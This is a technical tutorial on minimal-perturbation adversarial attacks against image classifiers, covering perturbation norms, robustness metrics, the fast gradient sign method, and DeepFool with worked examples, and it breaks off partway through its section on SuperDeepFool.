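# Minimal-perturbation adversarial attacks, from DeepFool to the one-pixel attack

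## What is the smallest change that fools a classifier, and how is it measured?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks. They do well on ordinary photographs, but a change too faint for a person to notice can change the label from "whale" to "turtle". Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation, and the altered picture an adversarial example.

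Minimal-perturbation attacks look for the smallest change that fools a classifier. DeepFool (2015) spreads a faint change over nearly the whole picture. The one-pixel attack changes only one pixel, but can change it to any colour.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines a classifier's robustness at a given input as the size of the smallest change to that input that alters the predicted label. Researchers can use this size to compare two networks, or to check whether a new training method has made a network harder to fool. No simple formula gives it for a neural network, so researchers estimate it by attacking the network.

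### Pictures, logits and the boundary

A network receives a picture as a list of numbers. A greyscale picture has one entry per pixel, which software commonly scales from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A colour picture has three entries per pixel, for red, green and blue. Three datasets recur in this field. MNIST holds greyscale handwritten digits of 784 pixels each. CIFAR-10 holds colour photographs in ten classes, each with 32 × 32 pixels and therefore 3,072 entries. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and networks usually receive its photographs at 224 × 224 pixels (50,176 pixels, 150,528 entries). Each picture is a point in a space with one dimension per entry, and changing the picture moves the point.

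The network computes one score, called a logit, per class from the vector x. For C classes, the logits are f_1(x) to f_C(x), and the label is the class with the highest logit. The decision boundary is the set of points where the two highest logits are equal.

The logit gap to a rival class is the current class's logit minus the rival's. If the current class, "whale", scores 7.1, while "turtle" scores 6.4 and "bus" 2.0, the gap is 0.7 to "turtle" and 5.1 to "bus". The boundary with "turtle" is not necessarily nearer, because the distance also depends on how fast each gap shrinks as the picture changes.

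The minimum-norm problem is then, for a picture x with label y and a perturbation δ:

minimise the size of δ, subject to (1) the highest logit at x + δ belonging to a class other than y, and (2) every entry of x + δ lying between 0 and 1.

The second condition keeps the result a real picture, since no pixel can be brighter than white. The meaning of y varies between papers. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* that if y is the correct label, a picture the classifier already gets wrong needs no change, so its distance is zero. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead require the change to alter the label the classifier currently gives, whether or not that label is correct.

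Attacks also differ in whether they can produce any new label (an untargeted attack) or must produce a chosen one (a targeted attack). The smallest possible change for a targeted attack is at least as large as for an untargeted one.

### Four ways to say how big a change is

The size of a perturbation has four common measures. ℓ0 is the number of entries that change. ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes. ℓ2 is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. ℓ∞ is the largest absolute change. As an example, we can compare two perturbations of a 2 × 2 pixel colour picture, which has 12 entries.

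| Perturbation | ℓ0, entries | ℓ0, pixels | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel: red +0.3, blue −0.4 | 2 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| All 12 entries: +0.1 each | 12 | 4 | 1.2 | 0.35 | 0.1 |

The one-pixel change is smaller by ℓ0 and ℓ1 but larger by ℓ2 and ℓ∞, so which perturbation is smaller depends on the measure. Unlike the other three, ℓ0 stays the same when every change is doubled, so minimising it does not keep the changes faint.

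Researchers also have not agreed on which measure is right. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued for ℓ∞. Digital images often use 8 bits per pixel and discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier's output should not change when every entry changes by less than that. The argument is sound, but it covers only very small changes. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, held that no such measure matches human judgements of similarity perfectly, and declined to pick a best one.

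The table's two ℓ0 columns show different counts, though papers call both ℓ0. Carlini and Wagner count the pixels in which at least one of the three colour values has changed, because they saw no sense in an attacker who may alter one colour of a pixel but not the others. In *σ-zero*, Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) count each colour value separately, so a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 entries that can change rather than 1,024 pixels.

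A limit of k pixels is looser than a limit of k entries, since it allows any change to k entries and some changes to as many as 3k. In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) treat the two limits as separate problems whose results are not directly comparable. Against a CIFAR-10 network hardened by adversarial training (training on perturbed pictures), their attack raised the error rate to 81.0% with a limit of 24 pixels and to 38.3% with a limit of 24 entries.

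### From a list of distances to a result

Attacks are either fixed-budget or minimum-norm. A fixed-budget attack searches for any perturbation that changes the label and is no larger than a preset maximum, usually written ε. A minimum-norm attack has no preset maximum and searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

Fixed-budget attacks are usually measured by their success rate at a given perturbation budget, ε. Minimum-norm attacks are often measured by the median distance, which *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) describes as the budget at which half the attacks succeed. The robustness curve plots the share of pictures that the classifier still gets right against the budget. At each budget, this share equals one minus the success rate.

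All three can be calculated from the same list of distances. Suppose a minimum-norm attack runs on five pictures and returns the ℓ2 distances 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. The first distance is 0 because the classifier already gets that picture wrong.

- **Success rate:** at a budget of 0.35, three of the five distances fit, which gives 60%. At 0.5 it is 80%.
- **Median distance:** 0.3, the middle value.
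- **Robustness curve:** it starts at 80%, the accuracy on unaltered pictures, and steps down to 60% at 0.1, 40% at 0.3, 20% at 0.4 and zero at 0.9.

A fixed-budget attack at 0.35 would have produced only the 60% figure, and anyone who wanted the figure for 0.5 would have to run the attack again. This is why Pintor and colleagues prefer minimum-norm attacks for measuring robustness.

These numbers can change if we exclude pictures the classifier got wrong before the attack. Without the one such picture here, the success rate at 0.35 is two out of four, or 50%. Croce and colleagues use both conventions in one paper and call the version that counts every picture "robust error".

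When the attack fails on a picture, *σ-zero* records the distance as infinite. If that happened to the fifth picture here, the median would stay at 0.3 and the curve would never drop below 20%. A curve that stays flat above zero at very large budgets is a reason to suspect the attack, since with no limit it could replace the picture with one from another class.

Neither the median nor a single success rate would reveal that problem, and both can also mislead about classifiers. For example, a second classifier with the distances 0, 0.25, 0.3, 0.32 and 0.35 would also have a median of 0.3. It would look stronger than the first at a budget of 0.2, where it would still classify 80% of the pictures correctly against 60%, but weaker at 0.5, where it would classify none correctly against 20%.

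Rankings of real classifiers can change with the perturbation budget. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) re-ranked 20 hardened CIFAR-10 networks over a range of ℓ2 budgets, and 17 of them moved by at least five places. Some of these changes may come from extreme budgets, where the scores are so close that tiny differences determine the order. Still, a ranking at one budget may not hold at others, which is why some recent benchmarks score networks over the whole range of budgets.

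### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

If an attack finds a perturbation of length 0.4 that changes the label, the smallest such perturbation has length 0.4 or less. Anyone can confirm this by running the network once on the altered picture. A smaller one, say of length 0.1, might still exist in a direction the attack never tried.

Attacks usually fail to try the right direction. A neural network's logit gap is not convex, so an attack that follows the gradient can settle on a part of the boundary that is closer than its surroundings but not the closest overall. For ℓ0, the attack must also choose which entries to change. Finding the true minimum is then NP-hard, and no known method avoids a search that becomes impractically large as the image grows.

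A measured robustness curve therefore lies on or above the true one, at least for the pictures tested, so a weak attack makes the classifier look more robust than it is. Scionis and colleagues note that if an attack keeps its best result, extra queries (forward or backward passes through the network) can lower the curve but never raise it.

The best-known example is defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first. It cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built stronger attacks and found adversarial examples for every picture they tried on distilled networks, which showed that the decision boundary had been close to those pictures even when earlier attacks failed.

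Smaller corrections to claimed accuracy under attack are routine. Pintor and colleagues list a CIFAR-10 network whose developers claimed 62.5% accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. By 2021 the best evaluation had lowered that figure to 59.5%.

Putting a lower bound on the distance requires proving that no perturbation below some size fools the classifier. Carlini and Wagner considered this much harder than finding an upper bound, and as of 2016 every attempt had relied on approximations.

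### The first two methods

An attack's search method depends on its access to the network. With white-box access, the attacker can read the weights and compute gradients, which show whether a small increase in each entry raises or lowers a score. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the outputs. Croce and colleagues distinguish black-box attacks that can see the class scores from those that see only the label, which is a harder setting. Both early methods are white-box.

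Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first posed the problem for deep networks, in ℓ2 and with a chosen target label. They could not solve it directly, so they replaced the hard condition "the label must change" with a penalty. Their attack minimises

c × (size of the perturbation) + (loss for the target label),

where the loss is low when the network favours the target and c sets the exchange rate between the two terms. A large c keeps the perturbation small but may leave the label as it was; a small c gets the label changed at the price of a bigger perturbation. The attack solves this problem again and again for different values of c, each time with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that works from gradients, and searches for the value that gives the closest successful picture. For a convex loss the procedure would be exact. For a neural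 network it is an approximation.

It worked well enough to make the point. On one small MNIST network the attack brought accuracy on the training pictures to zero with an average change of 0.058 per pixel, while random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors. So direction matters far more than size. (The 0.058 is a root-mean-square figure; multiplied by 28, the square root of 784, it becomes an ℓ2 length of about 1.6. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide by the length of the picture instead, so distances from different papers often need converting before anyone compares them.)

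But the method was slow. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that it took more than 50 seconds per picture on a laptop for one CIFAR-10 network. At that pace, the 10,000 test pictures would take nearly six days. They reported no figures for the method on ImageNet networks, and the average distortion that Szegedy and colleagues had reported there was based on 64 pictures.

Goodfellow and colleagues went to the other extreme with the fast gradient sign method, which needs one gradient and one step:

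δ = ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x).

Every entry moves up or down by the same amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss for the correct label. If a classifier's score is linear, meaning a weighted sum of the entries, and no entry may move by more than ε, an attacker raises the score most by moving each entry by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The score then rises by ε times the number of entries times the average size of a weight. On an ImageNet picture, shifting all 150,528 entries by 1/255 changes the score by about 590 times the average size of a weight. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same step to work on them, and with ε = 0.25 it made one MNIST network misread 89.4% of the digits.

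The attack is impressive, but it is a poor measure of distance, and Carlini and Wagner remark that it was not designed to be one. The user picks ε beforehand, so the perturbation has ℓ∞ size ε even if half as much would have fooled the classifier. Changing each of 784 pixels by 0.25 gives an ℓ2 length of 7 before clipping to valid values, compared with the 1.6 above, though the comparison is loose because the networks differ.

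One can search for the smallest ε that works, but *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that this search still follows a single sign vector, and the nearest boundary may lie in another direction. The step is exact for logistic regression, where the score is linear. In a nonlinear network, the gradient describes the score only near the starting point, so a larger step in the same direction may not help. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some datasets no ε fooled the network on every image, so they used the smallest ε that fooled it on 90% of them. On the same networks, their own method, DeepFool, found perturbations several times smaller than these, in a small fraction of the time that the attack of Szegedy and colleagues took.

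## How does DeepFool reach the decision boundary?

DeepFool is fast because it replaces most of the search with a formula. If a decision boundary is flat, a formula from elementary geometry gives the shortest path to it. A neural network's boundary is curved, so DeepFool treats it as flat near the current point, takes the step the formula gives, and repeats the process from each new point until the label changes.

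### The shortest step to a flat boundary

Take a classifier with only two classes, and let g(x) be the logit gap, which is positive at the starting picture x, zero on the boundary and negative on the far side. Suppose for now that it is linear:

g(x) = w·x + b,

where w·x is the weighted sum w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + … over all the entries. The boundary is then a hyperplane, the many-dimensional counterpart of a straight line on paper.

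A perturbation δ changes the gap by w·δ, so it reaches the boundary when w·δ = −g(x). Infinitely many perturbations do this. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality puts a limit on how short they can be: |w·δ| is never larger than ‖w‖ × ‖δ‖, where ‖ ‖ is the Euclidean length. Hence ‖δ‖ is at least g(x)/‖w‖. Only a perturbation that runs exactly along the line of w attains that minimum, and it is

δ = −(g(x) / ‖w‖²) × w.

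This step is perpendicular to the boundary. Its length is the gap between the two logits divided by the norm of the gap's gradient, so a picture can be close to the boundary either because the logits are nearly equal or because small changes to the picture change the gap quickly. For a linear classifier, the formula is exact, and no attack can reach the boundary with a shorter step.

### Curved boundaries

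In a neural network the gap is not linear, but close to any point x_i it behaves almost as if it were:

g(x_i + δ) ≈ g(x_i) + ∇g(x_i)·δ.

Here the gradient ∇g(x_i), the list of rates at which the gap changes with each entry of x_i, replaces w. For two classes, the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues runs as follows.

1. Compute the gap and its gradient at the current point.
2. Move by −(g(x_i) / ‖∇g(x_i)‖²) × ∇g(x_i), which would land exactly on the boundary if the gap were linear.
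3. If the label has changed, stop. Otherwise go back to the first step.

The perturbation is the sum of all the moves, multiplied at the end by 1.02.

An example with two entries shows why the last multiplication is there. The gap is x_1² + x_2² − 1, so the boundary is a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The starting point is (2, 0), whose true distance to the boundary is 1. The example ignores the rule that entries lie between 0 and 1.

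| Moves made | Position | Gap | Gradient | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0) | 3 | (4, 0) | (−0.75, 0) |
| 1 | (1.25, 0) | 0.5625 | (2.5, 0) | (−0.225, 0) |
| 2 | (1.025, 0) | 0.0506 | (2.05, 0) | (−0.0247, 0) |
| 3 | (1.0003, 0) | 0.0006 | | |

Three moves bring the point within 0.0003 of the circle, but it is still outside. Further moves would bring it closer but never across, so the label would stay the same. Multiplying the total move of −0.9997 by 1.02 puts the point at (0.980, 0), inside the circle, and the label changes. In exact arithmetic, a program that enlarged the perturbation only after the label changed would never finish here, so it has to check the label with the enlarged perturbation or cap the number of moves.

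The factor makes the reported distance 2% longer than the path that DeepFool found, which is small next to the differences between attacks.

### Newton's method with one equation and many unknowns

Newton's method also produces the positions 2, 1.25 and 1.025 in the table when applied to the equation x² − 1 = 0. It searches for a point where a function is zero by following the tangent line at the current point to zero, moving there and repeating. With a single unknown, the tangent reaches zero at only one place, so there is only one possible next position.

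DeepFool also solves one equation, g(x) = 0, but with an unknown for each entry in the picture, or 150,528 for a typical ImageNet network. The linearised equation has infinitely many solutions, and DeepFool takes the one nearest to the current point. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that this is a known technique, the normal flow method. *Simple Approximate Varieties for Sets of Empirical Points* (2010), a paper on fitting equations to imprecise data, describes the method for any system with fewer equations than unknowns. It finds the shortest solution of the linearised system, adds it to the current point, and repeats until the steps become negligible. DeepFool adds the rule of stopping when the label changes. The procedure can also be seen as gradient descent on the gap, with the formula resetting the step size each time.

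The link is useful because mathematicians have worked out when such iterations converge. Polyak and Tremba (2017), in *Solving underdetermined nonlinear equations by Newton-like method*, use two constants. L limits how quickly the gradient can change from place to place, and μ is the smallest length the gradient has anywhere in a ball around the starting point. Let q = L × g(x) / (2μ²). If q is below 1 and the ball is large enough to hold all the steps, the iteration reaches a point where g is zero, and after k steps the gap is at most

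(2μ²/L) × q^(2^k).

The exponent doubles at every step. If q is 0.5, the factor is 0.25, 0.06 and 0.004 after one, two and three steps. DeepFool can therefore finish in a few steps when the gap is small and the gradient steady. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because DeepFool converges in the circle example even though no choice of ball meets the condition.

*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) proves a similar result for DeepFool itself. The proof centres on showing that the length of each step is at most L/(2μ) times the square of the previous step's length. In the circle example, L is 2 and μ is 2 along the path, so after a first step of 0.75 the second can be at most 0.28, and it is actually 0.225.

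Their theorem also requires the boundary to lie within a distance (μ/L)² of the picture, which cannot be right as printed because the condition depends on how the pixels are scaled. Rescaling them from 0–1 to 0–255 leaves DeepFool's path the same in the new units, but multiplies the distance by 255 and the limit by 255². The same classifier could therefore meet the condition on only one of the two scales. Polyak and Tremba's condition does not change with the scale.

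Neither theorem strictly covers most image networks, because they contain ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and the input itself for a positive one. The gradient jumps where a unit's input crosses zero, so no finite L exists. *A Newton-type Method for Non-smooth Under-determined Systems of Equations* (2025) extends the same kind of step to functions with such kinks, but it deals with equations in general, not classifiers.

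A nearly flat gap is another danger. The step length is the gap divided by the gradient's length, so a tiny gradient produces a step far beyond the region where the linear approximation holds. Polyak and Tremba guard against this by shortening the steps while the gap is large compared with the slope. Their version converges from any starting point, provided L and μ hold everywhere. DeepFool always takes the full step, and it sometimes fails to change the label. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that it succeeded on 99.1% of pictures for an ordinary ImageNet network but on only 93.4% for an MNIST network hardened against attack.

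### Choosing among rival classes

With more than two classes, there is a boundary between the predicted class and each other class, and DeepFool moves the input toward the nearest one. It compares distances rather than logit gaps because the class with the smallest gap may not have the nearest boundary.

For each rival class k, let d_k be the gradient of the rival's logit minus the gradient of the current class's logit. This vector points in the direction in which the rival catches up fastest. The distance to the boundary with class k is then

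(logit gap to k) / ‖d_k‖.

DeepFool computes this ratio for every rival, picks the smallest, and moves by (gap / ‖d_k‖²) × d_k.

Suppose a classifier assigns the logits 5, 4 and 3 to an image with two input values, so it predicts the first class. Let the gradient difference relative to the first class be (1, 0) for the second class and (3, 4) for the third.

- **Second class:** the gap is 1 and the gradient difference has length 1, so the distance is 1.
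- **Third class:** the gap is 2 and the gradient difference has length 5, so the distance is 0.4.

The attack therefore moves toward the third class, although that class has the lowest score. The step is (2/25) × (3, 4) = (0.24, 0.32). It reduces the gap to the third class by 3 × 0.24 + 4 × 0.32 = 2, which closes it. The gap to the second class shrinks only from 1 to 0.76, so the first and third classes are now tied for the highest score. Multiplying the step by 1.02 then changes the label to the third class.

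If all the logits are linear, this single step is the true minimum. The region where the original class has the highest logit is then a polyhedron, and each of its flat faces is a boundary with another class. A step straight to the nearest face cannot cross another face first, because the others are farther away.

In a neural network the region's faces are curved, so at each step DeepFool approximates the region with a polyhedron based on the current gradients, moves to its nearest face, and computes a new polyhedron from there. The rival class it moves toward can change between steps. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes the attack as untargeted and says it stops as soon as the label differs from the original.

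Comparing the rival classes takes the most computation. Each class needs its own gradient, so a complete comparison on ImageNet takes 1,000 backward passes through the network at every step. Yet Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues count an average of only 23 gradient computations per picture for DeepFool on an ImageNet network. They must have compared only a few rivals, presumably the highest-scoring ones, or counted a whole batch of gradients as one. Comparing only the highest-scoring rivals saves a lot of time, but it can miss a low-scoring class whose boundary is close, like the third class in the example above.

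### Other norms

The derivation used the Euclidean length in one place only, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Hölder's inequality generalises it to the other measures:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q × ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

If we measure the perturbation with any ℓp norm, the distance to a flat boundary is the logit gap divided by the dual norm, ℓq, of the gradient difference. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, while ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are duals of each other.

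For ℓ∞, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute gradient entries, and the shortest step changes every entry by the same amount:

(gap / ‖d_k‖₁) × sign(d_k).

For ℓ1, the dual norm of the gradient is its largest absolute entry. The general formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues does not work in this case because q becomes infinite, but Polyak and Tremba give the step explicitly. It puts the whole change into the entry with the largest absolute gradient. A few such steps change only a few entries, so the perturbation is sparse.

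In the example with logits 5, 4 and 3, the third class is nearest by all three measures, but the steps look quite different.

| Norm of the perturbation | Distance to second class | Distance to third class | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 1 | 2/5 = 0.4 | (0.24, 0.32) |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 2/7 ≈ 0.29 | (2/7, 2/7) |
| ℓ1 | 1 | 2/4 = 0.5 | (0, 0.5) |

The norm can also change which competing class is nearest. If the third class had a gap of 1.2 and a gradient difference of (1, 1), its ℓ2 distance would be 0.85, and the attack would still choose it under the ℓ2 norm. Its ℓ1 distance would be 1.2, so under the ℓ1 norm the attack would choose the second class instead.

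The ℓ∞ step resembles the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which also moves every entry by the same amount. However, DeepFool calculates the step size from the logit gap, while the user chooses it in the fast gradient sign method. DeepFool also aims at one rival class, while the fast gradient sign method follows the gradient of the training loss. For the usual loss, this gradient is an average of the gradient differences for all the rival classes, weighted by the probability the network gives each one. The two methods therefore move in the same direction when there are only two classes, but with a thousand classes the average may not point directly at any of the boundaries.

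None of these formulas keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. A DeepFool perturbation can therefore make a pixel brighter than white, and clipping the pixel back into range can undo the label change. When Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared their extension of DeepFool with other attacks, they clipped the images it produced to the valid range to make the comparison fair.

### The 2015 experiments

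Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested DeepFool on six networks, two for each of three standard datasets. For MNIST, they trained a small fully connected network and a small convolutional one, LeNet. For CIFAR-10, they trained a larger LeNet and a Network in Network model. For ImageNet, they used two pretrained networks, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet. All six are now outdated, and the results matter mainly as a baseline for later comparisons.

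The table gives the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation divided by that of the image, averaged over the test set (the validation set for ImageNet), with the running time per image in brackets.

| Network | Test error | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | Attack of Szegedy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 1% | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 1.7% | 0.11 (50 ms) | 0.39 (10 ms) | 0.12 (over 2 s) |
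| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 11.5% | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 22.6% | 0.030 (220 ms) | 0.13 (50 ms) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
| CaffeNet (ImageNet) | 42.6% | 0.0027 (510 ms) | 0.035 (50 ms) | not reported |
| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 31.3% | 0.0019 (800 ms) | 0.047 (80 ms) | not reported |

The ImageNet times come from a graphics card and the others from a 2015 laptop, so only times in the same row are comparable.

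DeepFool's advantage over the attack of Szegedy and colleagues is almost entirely speed. It was at least 30 times faster on all four networks, while its perturbations were between 4% and 23% shorter. On Network in Network, the two attacks' perturbations were nearly the same length. In 2015, such close results from two different methods suggested that both were near the true minimum, but the methods could also have shared a weakness, since each follows local gradients.

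DeepFool is fast because it takes few steps. It usually fooled these networks in fewer than three iterations. The number has changed little with newer networks. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report that DeepFool typically needs fewer than four iterations on the best image classifiers of their time.

On the ImageNet networks, perturbations with about 1/370 and 1/530 of the picture's norm were enough to change the classification. The paper describes the perturbations as 1,000 times smaller than the picture, which overstates how small they were. These were the first measurements of this kind on networks of that size, and they showed that good accuracy on ordinary photographs did not protect the networks against such small changes.

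#### How fair was the fast gradient baseline?

The fast gradient sign method does much worse than DeepFool in this table, partly because of how the comparison was set up. Its perturbations have 3.5 to 5 times the L2 norm of DeepFool's on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 13 times on CaffeNet and 25 times on GoogLeNet. On the MNIST LeNet, their norm is as large as that of the image itself.

DeepFool computes a separate distance for each picture, whereas the fast gradient sign method was run with a single ε for the whole test set, the one that fooled the network on 90% of the pictures. If ten pictures need step sizes of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.10, the smallest common size that fools nine of them is 0.09, and it is applied to all ten. The average they need is 0.055, so the common step size inflates the average distance by almost two-thirds. A few pictures that are harder to fool can inflate it much more.

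Averaging individual distances was not possible because the older method failed on some pictures in some datasets, which would have made its average infinite. The 90% rule also helps the older method a little, because it leaves out the hardest tenth of the pictures for that method but not for DeepFool.

Measuring in ℓ2 also puts the older method at a disadvantage, because a sign step is the most efficient step in ℓ∞, not in ℓ2. For a linear classifier with normally distributed weights, a sign step with the best possible ε is still about 25% longer in ℓ2 than the best ℓ2 step. The DeepFool paper also reports the comparison in ℓ∞, using the version of DeepFool made for that norm. In that comparison, distance is the largest change to any entry divided by the image's largest entry.

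| Network | DeepFool (ℓ∞) | Fast gradient sign | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 0.10 | 0.26 | 2.6 |
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.8 |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 0.008 | 0.024 | 3.0 |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 0.015 | 0.028 | 1.9 |

DeepFool still finds smaller perturbations than the fast gradient sign method on every network, but now by a factor of two to three, down from 3.5 to 5. The fast gradient sign method still used a single ε for all images here, so the remaining gap reflects both the quality of the direction and the effect of the common step size.

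Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, later compared DeepFool with the fast gradient method, using the smallest successful ε for each picture. They tested 1,000 pictures each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 250 from ImageNet. They report median squared distances, so we take square roots to compare lengths. The fast gradient perturbations were 3.1 times as long as DeepFool's on MNIST and 2.1 times as long on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, they were 2.3 times as long for VGG-19, 3.7 times for ResNet-50 and 4.3 times for Inception-v3.

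So DeepFool still has an advantage in a fairer test, but it is a factor of two to four, compared with as much as 25 in the original paper. Some of the difference may come from the use of different networks and of medians, which a few very large distances barely affect. But the 2015 ImageNet figures almost certainly overstate how much DeepFool gains from its better directions.

### Greedy steps

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that their algorithm is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. Each step is the shortest one from the current point to the linearised boundary, but the algorithm never checks whether the sum of the steps is the shortest way from the original image to the boundary. In the circle example it is, because every step points at the centre. On a less regular boundary, the steps can change direction, and the point they reach may not be the closest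 one to the original image.

The theory of Newton's method does not help with this. Polyak and Tremba note that an equation with more unknowns than conditions generally has many solutions. Their method finds just one of them, and they cannot guarantee that it is the closest to the starting point. They leave a method for finding the closest solution to future research.

DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. Its perturbations were very small, and smaller than those of the two earlier attacks, but that comparison cannot show how close they come to the true distance to the decision boundary. The DeepFool paper still recommends the method as a way to "reliably quantify the robustness" of classifiers, and uses it to measure robustness in its own retraining experiments. That recommendation was stronger than the evidence. Moosavi-Dezfooli, who co-wrote the paper, later showed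 with Abdollahpoorrostam and Abroshan that DeepFool's perturbations are often longer than they need to be.

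## Why is DeepFool's perturbation often larger than necessary?

Nobody knows the true distance to a large network's decision boundary, but we can still tell that a perturbation is too long. The shortest ℓ2 perturbation has two properties that anyone with access to the network can check, and DeepFool's perturbations often have neither.

### Two conditions for a minimal perturbation

The first condition for a minimal perturbation is that the perturbed image lies exactly on the decision boundary. If it lies beyond the boundary, a slightly shorter perturbation in the same direction also changes the label.

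The second is that the perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary at the point where it ends. Otherwise, part of it runs along the boundary, and removing a little of that part gives a shorter perturbation that still ends, to a first approximation, on the boundary. Let n be the direction in which the logit gap falls fastest at the end point. This direction, the normal, is perpendicular to the boundary there. A minimal perturbation δ is a multiple of n, so the cosine of the angle between them,

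(δ·n) / (‖δ‖ × ‖n‖),

equals 1.

Both conditions assume that the limits on pixel values do not restrict the perturbation. The second also needs a smooth boundary at the end point, but the boundary of a ReLU network has creases. If a crease points towards the picture, the nearest boundary point can lie on it. For example, if the gap is 1 + |x_2| − x_1 and the starting point is (0, 0), the nearest boundary point is (1, 0), which is on a crease. The cosine between the perturbation to that point and the normal on either side is only 0.71.

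DeepFool's perturbation can be larger than necessary for two reasons. It stops at the first point with a new label, however far beyond the boundary that point is. Its greedy steps can also point in different directions, so together they may not take the shortest route to the boundary. Suppose it moves 0.3 to the right and then 0.4 upwards, and reaches a flat, horizontal boundary. The combined perturbation has length 0.5, but going straight up would have taken only 0.4. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, attribute the problem to DeepFool having nothing that pulls its steps back towards the original image.

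### A curved boundary with two entries

A single step can miss both conditions. Let the gap be

g(x) = 2 − x_1 − x_2²,

so that the boundary is a parabola, and ignore the rule that entries lie between 0 and 1. The gap falls fastest in the direction (1, 2x_2).

At (0, 0.5), the gap is 1.75 and shrinks fastest in the direction (1, 1). DeepFool therefore moves by (1.75/2) × (1, 1) = (0.875, 0.875), a step of length 1.237. This step would bring a linear gap to zero, but the squared term grows faster than its tangent, so the actual gap is now −0.766. DeepFool stops at this point, well past the boundary, because the label has changed.

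Shrinking the step until it just touches the boundary leaves (0.658, 0.658), with length 0.931. The normal there is (1, 2.317), at an angle of about 22 degrees to the step. To remove the sideways part, we project the perturbation onto the normal:

((δ·n) / ‖n‖²) × n = 0.343 × (1, 2.317) = (0.343, 0.794).

Its length is 0.865, and it ends barely past the boundary, at a gap of −0.019.

| Perturbation | Value | Length | Excess over the minimum |
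|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool's step | (0.875, 0.875) | 1.237 | 44% |
| Shrunk back to the boundary | (0.658, 0.658) | 0.931 | 9% |
| Projected onto the normal | (0.343, 0.794) | 0.865 | 1% |
| True minimum | (0.308, 0.801) | 0.858 | 0% |

The table leaves out DeepFool's final multiplication by 1.02, which would make its step slightly longer still.

### When both conditions hold at the wrong point

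At (0, 0) on the same classifier, the gap is 2 and falls fastest in the direction (1, 0). DeepFool moves to (2, 0), exactly on the boundary, then scales the perturbation by 1.02 to cross it. The normal at (2, 0) is (1, 0), parallel to the perturbation. Both conditions hold, but (2, 0) is 2 away from the starting point, while the boundary points (0.5, 1.225) and (0.5, −1.225) are only 1.323 away.

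The squared distance from (0, 0) to the boundary point at height x_2 is 4 − 3x_2² + x_2⁴. This has a local maximum at x_2 = 0, so the point DeepFool found is farther away than the boundary points on either side of it. Creases and pixel limits aside, a perturbation that fails the conditions is longer than necessary, but one that meets them may be too long as well.

### DeepFool on real networks

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested DeepFool against both conditions. To test whether its perturbations end on the boundary, they computed them for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on a ResNet-18 network, multiplied each by factors below 1, and counted how many still changed the label. If the perturbations ended on the boundary, the count would drop sharply just below 1, but it did so only near 0.9.

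The second test shrank each perturbation back to the boundary and measured its angle to the normal. The cosines varied widely rather than clustering near 1. On CIFAR-10, the cosine was 0.89 for LeNet, a small older network, but only 0.14 for ResNet-18 and 0.21 for WRN-28-10, a wide residual network. The last two correspond to angles of about 82 and 78 degrees, so on these networks most of DeepFool's perturbation runs along the boundary.

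### SuperDeepFool

SuperDeepFool adds the projection from the worked example to DeepFool. For several classes, it works as follows.

1. Run DeepFool from the current point until the label changes.
2. At the point it reaches, compute the gradient of the new class's logit minus the gradient of the original class's logit. This difference, w, serves as the normal.
3. Replace the whole perturbation, measured from the original picture, with its projection onto w.
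4. If the label is still changed, stop. If the projection has undone the change, go back to the first step.

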